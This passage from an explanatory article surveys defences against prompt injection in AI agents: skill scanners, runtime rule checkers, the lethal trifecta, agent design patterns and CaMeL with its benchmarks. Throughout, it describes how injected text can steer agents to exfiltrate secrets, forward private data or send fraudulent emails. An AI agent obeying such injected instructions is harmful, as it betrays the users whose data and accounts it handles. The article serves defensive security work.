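Snyk reported that its critical detectors caught 90 to 100% of the confirmed malicious skills and flagged none of the 100 most-used skills on skills.sh, another marketplace. The detection rate is partly circular because the team assembled the malicious set by checking skills that the scanner had flagged, which excluded any malicious skill that escaped every detector. The false-alarm result is weaker than it looks because Snyk had tuned the detectors to avoid flagging popular legitimate skills. Even without that tuning, zero alarms in 100 skills would be compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, at 95% confidence.

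Most of this is the kind of detection that Beurer-Kellner called insufficient in 2024, since an attacker can run the same scanner and revise a skill until it passes. A skill can also change after the scan. One from the site Moltbook downloads its instructions again every time it runs, so whoever controls the server can change the instructions for every user's agent without publishing a new version.

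Scanning skills before installation is still easier to justify than relying on a filter in a running agent, because a person has time to review what the scanner flags. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend that marketplaces hold back skills with critical findings until someone has reviewed them. ClawHub has since begun screening skills with the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, according to Unit 42, the research team at security company Palo Alto Networks.

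Some of the scanner's categories also don't require judging whether a skill is malicious. For example, it flagged 17.7% of ClawHub's skills for fetching third-party content. Many of these skills are harmless, but the content they fetch could carry an injection, and an attacker can't remove that risk by changing the wording. Scanning is therefore consistent with Beurer-Kellner's position, as long as nobody treats a clean result as a reason to drop the rules on what the agent may do.

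### The scanner and Guardrails in late 2026

MCP-scan is now Snyk Agent Scan. Snyk says it can run once or at regular intervals in the background. In May 2025, Invariant Labs also recommended a proxy mode that checked MCP traffic while the agent worked, but Snyk no longer lists it. The scanner sends tool descriptions and skills to Snyk for analysis. To read the descriptions, it has to start the local MCP servers, which may run malicious code, so Snyk advises scanning untrusted servers in a sandbox.

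Snyk's newer documentation, reproduced in TypingMind's *Snyk Agent Scan*, lists toxic flows only among the capabilities of a version that Snyk plans to retire. Later versions score separate risks, such as exposure to untrusted text or to private data. These risks can combine into a toxic flow, but a user may have to work out how.

Guardrails remains available, and SourcePulse's *invariant by invariantlabs-ai* lists it as a rule-based layer for agent security. Snyk now sells a separate runtime control, Agent Behavior Governance, generally available since July 2026, according to Snyk's *What's new?*. It works with Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Like the 2024 analyser, it takes the whole session into account and checks each action before it runs. According to Snyk's *The New Security Control Point* (2026), an organisation can have it log a risky action, block it, steer the agent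 towards a safer one or ask the user for approval. Snyk does not credit the product to Beurer-Kellner.

Snyk's *Agent Behavior Governance* limits checks to 5,000 per machine per day. The product can check an action both before and after it runs, so if each check counts separately, the limit allows 2,500 tool calls. A busy team of coding agents could plausibly exceed that, and any unchecked call would be unprotected.

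Snyk also advertises that the product acts on "patterns and intent". A control based on intent could let the lunch menu through, which the 2024 rule would block. But the trace does not record intent, so the software has to infer it from text that an attacker may have partly written.

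## How his case relates to the lethal trifecta, design patterns and CaMeL

Guardrails and the products that followed it leave the agent as it is and check what it does. Simon Willison responds to the same attacks by leaving out one of the agent's abilities. Other researchers, including Beurer-Kellner in one paper, want developers to build the agent differently.

### The lethal trifecta

An agent has what Willison calls the lethal trifecta if it can access private data, read untrusted content and send data out. In May 2025, he applied the phrase to the GitHub attack that Invariant Labs had published, in which a single server supplied all three. In July, when Invariant Labs (2025) announced toxic flow analysis, Beurer-Kellner, Milanta and Fischer adopted the phrase for one of the dangers the method looks for.

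An attacker can steal data through an agent only when the agent has all three abilities, so removing any one of them stops the theft. In *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup*, Willison (2025) says the ability to send data out is usually the easiest to remove, but data can leave by unexpected routes. Microsoft 365 Copilot would contact only approved domains, but these included a Microsoft Teams domain where a researcher found a link that forwarded requests to any server.

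Agents can also cause harm other than theft. An agent that cannot send anything out may still follow instructions on a web page to delete the user's files. The Agents Rule of Two addresses this by allowing an agent at most two of three abilities: processing untrusted input, accessing sensitive systems and changing things outside itself. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar calls the rule a generalisation of the trifecta. It covers the deleted files if the place where they are stored counts as a sensitive system.

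In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) argues that people who connect their own tools should avoid the lethal combination entirely. That advice rules out an email assistant, which needs all three abilities to do its job. Beurer-Kellner's rules can depend on the order of an agent's actions, so they could let the assistant keep its tools but block it from sending anything once it has read both private data and a stranger's message. This permits more work than Willison's advice, but it relies on someone writing the rule correctly, which is harder than disconnecting a tool.

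### The design patterns

The design patterns paper of June 2025, whose corresponding author is Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich, is written for agent developers. In it, Beurer-Kellner and his colleagues say it is "unlikely that general-purpose agents can provide meaningful and reliable safety guarantees" as long as they rely on current language models. This is more pessimistic than the 2024 analyser paper, which offered strict guarantees for such agents. The positions are compatible because the analyser enforces only written rules, while the patterns are meant to rule out harmful actions that nobody listed. Still, a month later Beurer-Kellner again released a tool for general-purpose agents, so he evidently did not think developers should give up on securing them.

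The group's guiding principle is that once an agent has read untrusted input, its designers must make it "impossible for that input to trigger any consequential actions", meaning actions that harm the system or its surroundings. The six patterns aim to do this by limiting the tasks an agent can perform.

| Pattern | How it limits the agent |
| --- | --- |
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results. A customer service bot might only fetch a link to the last order or point to the password settings. |
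| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted data. |
| Map-reduce | A separate model with no tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as whether it is an invoice. A further step combines the answers. |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted text. Another reads that text but has no tools. |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program for the whole task, and the software then runs it on the untrusted data. |
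| Context minimisation | The system deletes text that the model no longer needs. It might turn a customer's request into a database query and drop the request, so a demand for a discount cannot influence the reply. |

The paper illustrates plan-then-execute with a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. The plan has two calls, one to read the calendar and one to email the boss at a fixed address. An attacker who has put text in a calendar entry cannot add a third call or change the recipient, but can rewrite the body of the email. The boss might then receive an email from the user's own account requesting an urgent payment. Sending that email is surely a consequential action, so this pattern alone does not satisfy the group's principle, and the group acknowledges that it does not prevent every injection.

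The stricter patterns take away more of the agent's usefulness. In the safest design that the paper by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues gives for a coding agent that has to use unfamiliar software, a model without tools converts the documentation into a rigid description of the software's functions, with names of at most 30 characters. The coding agent loses all the explanations and examples. In his notes on the paper, Willison wondered whether even this was safe, since an attacker could give a function the 29-character name run_rm_dash_rf_for_compliance, which refers to a command that deletes files.

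### How CaMeL works

Willison (2023) proposed the dual LLM pattern in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. The planning model handles untrusted text only by reference. It can have the software display "summary 1" without receiving the summary's text, so nothing in that text can change its plan.

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues found a gap in this design in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), the Google DeepMind paper that introduced CaMeL. Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The planning model never sees the notes, but the model that extracts the address does, and text planted there by an attacker can make it return the attacker's address. The agent then follows the original plan but sends the document to the attacker. Debenedetti also co-wrote the design patterns paper, which cites CaMeL as its example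 of code-then-execute. Beurer-Kellner did not co-write the CaMeL paper.

CaMeL closes the gap by tracking where each value came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a user who wants the agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting:

1. The planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the email, extracts an address and sends the reminder.
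2. The interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the first line. It stores the email and labels it with its source and with who may read it.
3. The quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address.
4. The interpreter labels the address as derived from the email, and therefore as untrusted.
5. Before the reminder goes out, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that checks the labels. If the user's policies already trust the address, the interpreter sends the reminder. If not, it can ask the user.

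An injection in the email can still change the address at step 3, but it can't add a line to the program, and the policy may catch the wrong address at step 5. The label for permitted readers prevents a different leak. If only Bob may read a document, a policy can block any message that would send part of it to someone else, even someone the user knows.

### CaMeL compared with the analyser

The analyser and CaMeL both use ordinary code to decide whether a tool call may run. The analyser monitors an agent that reads everything and chooses each step as it goes, while CaMeL separates planning from reading.

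| Approach | What it guarantees | Who writes the policy | What usefulness it costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Avoiding the trifecta | No theft of private data, if one ability is truly absent | Nobody, but someone must choose the tools | Jobs that need all three abilities |
| Beurer-Kellner's analyser | No breach of a written rule, if the trace is complete | The developer | Harmless actions that match a rule |
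| CaMeL | Untrusted text adds no actions, and values obey the policies on their labels | The planning model sets the actions; users or administrators write the data policies | Jobs whose next step depends on what the agent reads |

CaMeL handles two of the earlier examples better. It could let through the lunch menu that the analyser's Slack rule blocks, because the customer feedback never enters the planning model's context. If the user supplied the menu, the interpreter can determine that no part of the message came from the spreadsheet. CaMeL would also stop the GitHub attack without needing a rule about repositories. When a user asks for a look at the open issues, the planning model writes a program that fetches and summarises them. The malicious issue could spoil the summary, but it couldn't add a step that reads private files.

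The analyser is better suited to requests to fix whatever the issues describe, because the planning model can't choose which files to open before the issues are read. An ordinary agent limited to one repository per session can read the issues and then work freely inside that repository.

Both systems depend on someone getting the policies right. Debenedetti and colleagues admit that CaMeL's users have to specify and maintain its policies, and that approval fatigue remains a problem. Willison, who has two decades of experience in application security, writes that he is nervous about ordinary users having to think about security policies.

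### What the redesign costs

Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo, the benchmark that Beurer-Kellner helped create. Later tests on the benchmark confirmed CaMeL's security but found that it made agents much less useful. *SecureClaw* (2026) reported that none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. *Kairos* (2026) ran CaMeL with the data policies switched on. With one of the models tested, 0.4% of attacks succeeded and CaMeL completed 40.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 87.0% for the same agent with no defence.

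Both papers present a rival defence, so their authors had no reason to get the best out of CaMeL. CaMeL's performance also depends heavily on the set-up, because the planning model has to write code that handles a tool's output before anyone has seen it. To do that, the model needs a full description of the output format. AgentDojo's own tool descriptions don't include one, so CaMeL's creators had to add it for their tests. A rerun without these format descriptions would make CaMeL look less useful than it is.

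Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, did supply these descriptions. They tested teams of agents on 112 industrial tasks with five different models. Running each agent under CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They used no data policies to block actions, so these drops come from fixing the plan in advance.

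Peters-Gill and colleagues also measured security, on a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents. CaMeL reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-4.1 from 36.1% to 0.5%. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, so on this benchmark CaMeL made it somewhat less useful and no more secure. They caution that the attacks were fixed in advance, and that attackers who adapt have succeeded against every leading model tested. Even so, anyone trying to persuade a company to rebuild its agents will now find the benefit hard to demonstrate on the standard test.

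AgentDojo may also overstate CaMeL's usefulness. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan partway through. An agent asked to pay a bill from a named file, for example, can plan to read the file and make the payment before it does either. They wrote 60 tasks that all require replanning and contain helpful instructions from third parties, such as a checkout page that asks the user to log in first. CaMeL and other defences that rely on an initial plan lost much of their usefulness on these tasks. This supports the point Beurer-Kellner made in 2025 with his example of installing a software library.

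### Extensions of CaMeL

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL's guarantee can fail when agents work together. In one test, where each agent ran under CaMeL, a coordinating agent asked a database agent for information on job applicants and told a messaging agent to send a summary to Julie on Slack. An attacker's text in the database ended up in the summary, which the coordinator included in its instruction to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole instruction as a trusted request and also emailed the applicants' data to the attacker. The researchers' extension, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. It stopped every attack in their tests but lowered the success rate on the industrial tasks by another 3.2 points.

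*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts the design to agents that look at a screen and click. The planning model can't see the screen, so it has to write a branch for everything that might appear. The average plan contained about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. The agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker still can't add a branch, but can trick the agent into taking the wrong one, for instance with an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice. CaMeL's data policies help little with this, because a click has no fixed meaning for a policy to check.

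*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the program before any of it runs. If an organisation requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network, the software can reject a plan that lacks the approval step and report the omission to the planning model. CaMeL alone would detect the problem only when it reached the disconnection, perhaps after a long and expensive analysis.

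### Agreement and dissent in 2026

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, from May 2026, comes close to Beurer-Kellner's thesis. Its authors, who work at Google, NVIDIA, the security company Gray Swan, several universities and elsewhere, argue that developers should treat the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats a program, and enforce security outside it. Like Invariant Labs, they want this to complement training. They analyse eleven real attacks and find that every one involved a failure to control the flow of information. They chose the cases themselves, but the finding supports Beurer-Kellner's decision to write rules about flows as well as about access to individual tools.

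One of their cases shows how easily a rule can miss something. Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could contact unknown servers, but it let the ping command through. Ping looks up a server's address, and an attacker used that lookup to send out a developer's secret keys. They regard writing policies as an unsolved problem. An agent's permissions have to follow from a request in ordinary language and change as the task proceeds, and nobody can yet verify that a policy captures what the user meant.

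*Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026), written mainly at NVIDIA, argues that fixed plans break too easily for general-purpose agents, since a missing software package is enough to break one. It proposes letting the agent revise its plan and its permissions, with a model judging whether each revision is safe. To make that model harder to manipulate, it would receive only a structured description of the proposed change, never the raw text from outside. Chaowei Xiao co-wrote both this paper and *AgentDyn*, so their criticisms of fixed plans are not fully independent.

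This proposal gives a model some of the authority Beurer-Kellner wanted to put in fixed rules. It is easier to defend than a general injection detector, because the model answers a narrow question about input that an attacker can only partly control. But it doesn't settle every case. If a web page recommends a malicious package that seems relevant, Xiang and colleagues think the decision may need a person or a company policy.

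*Securing Agentic AI* (2026) calls for checking an agent's behaviour over time instead of checking single actions. The 2024 analyser already did this within a session.

The AI companies have accepted much of the case. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) tells customers that "instructions alone are a weak defense" and that untrusted text must not be able to authorise consequential actions. Its example is a coding agent that may propose a fix but not merge it. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, praises CaMeL's guarantees but doubts that fixed controls alone can balance security with usefulness, and suggests adding classifiers that detect attacks. It also says that developers, deployers, toolmakers and users share responsibility for security. That is reasonable, since only the deployer knows what an agent can reach,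 but companies that sell models also benefit from putting some of the burden on their customers.

### Adoption

In May 2026, McKerchar wrote that no mainstream agent product had adopted CaMeL or the dual LLM pattern. He named Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub Copilot Agent and Gemini CLI. He advised security teams to assume that attackers will control the model and to limit the damage with sandboxes, restricted credentials and network controls.

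Microsoft has since moved partway towards such a design. In *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (20 May 2026), it announced that its Agent Framework now includes FIDES, which labels content as trusted or untrusted and as public or private, and carries the labels through tool calls. In the research version that Foerster and colleagues describe, the planning model chooses one action at a time without seeing the tool outputs, which is less rigid than following a complete plan. But Agent Framework is a kit for developers who build their own agents, not one of the products on McKerchar's list. Microsoft has also described prototypes that add such labels to GitHub Copilot's command-line agent, which is closer to a product that many programmers use.

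To use CaMeL, a company must replace the loop at the centre of its agent, describe every tool in detail and accept that some tasks will fail. CaMeL also slows the agent significantly more than simple prompts or filters do, according to *ToolFence* (2026). A checker like Beurer-Kellner's can be attached to an agent people already use, and Snyk now does this with Claude Code and Cursor. Its guarantee is narrower, but a company can start with one rule and see how much work that rule interrupts.
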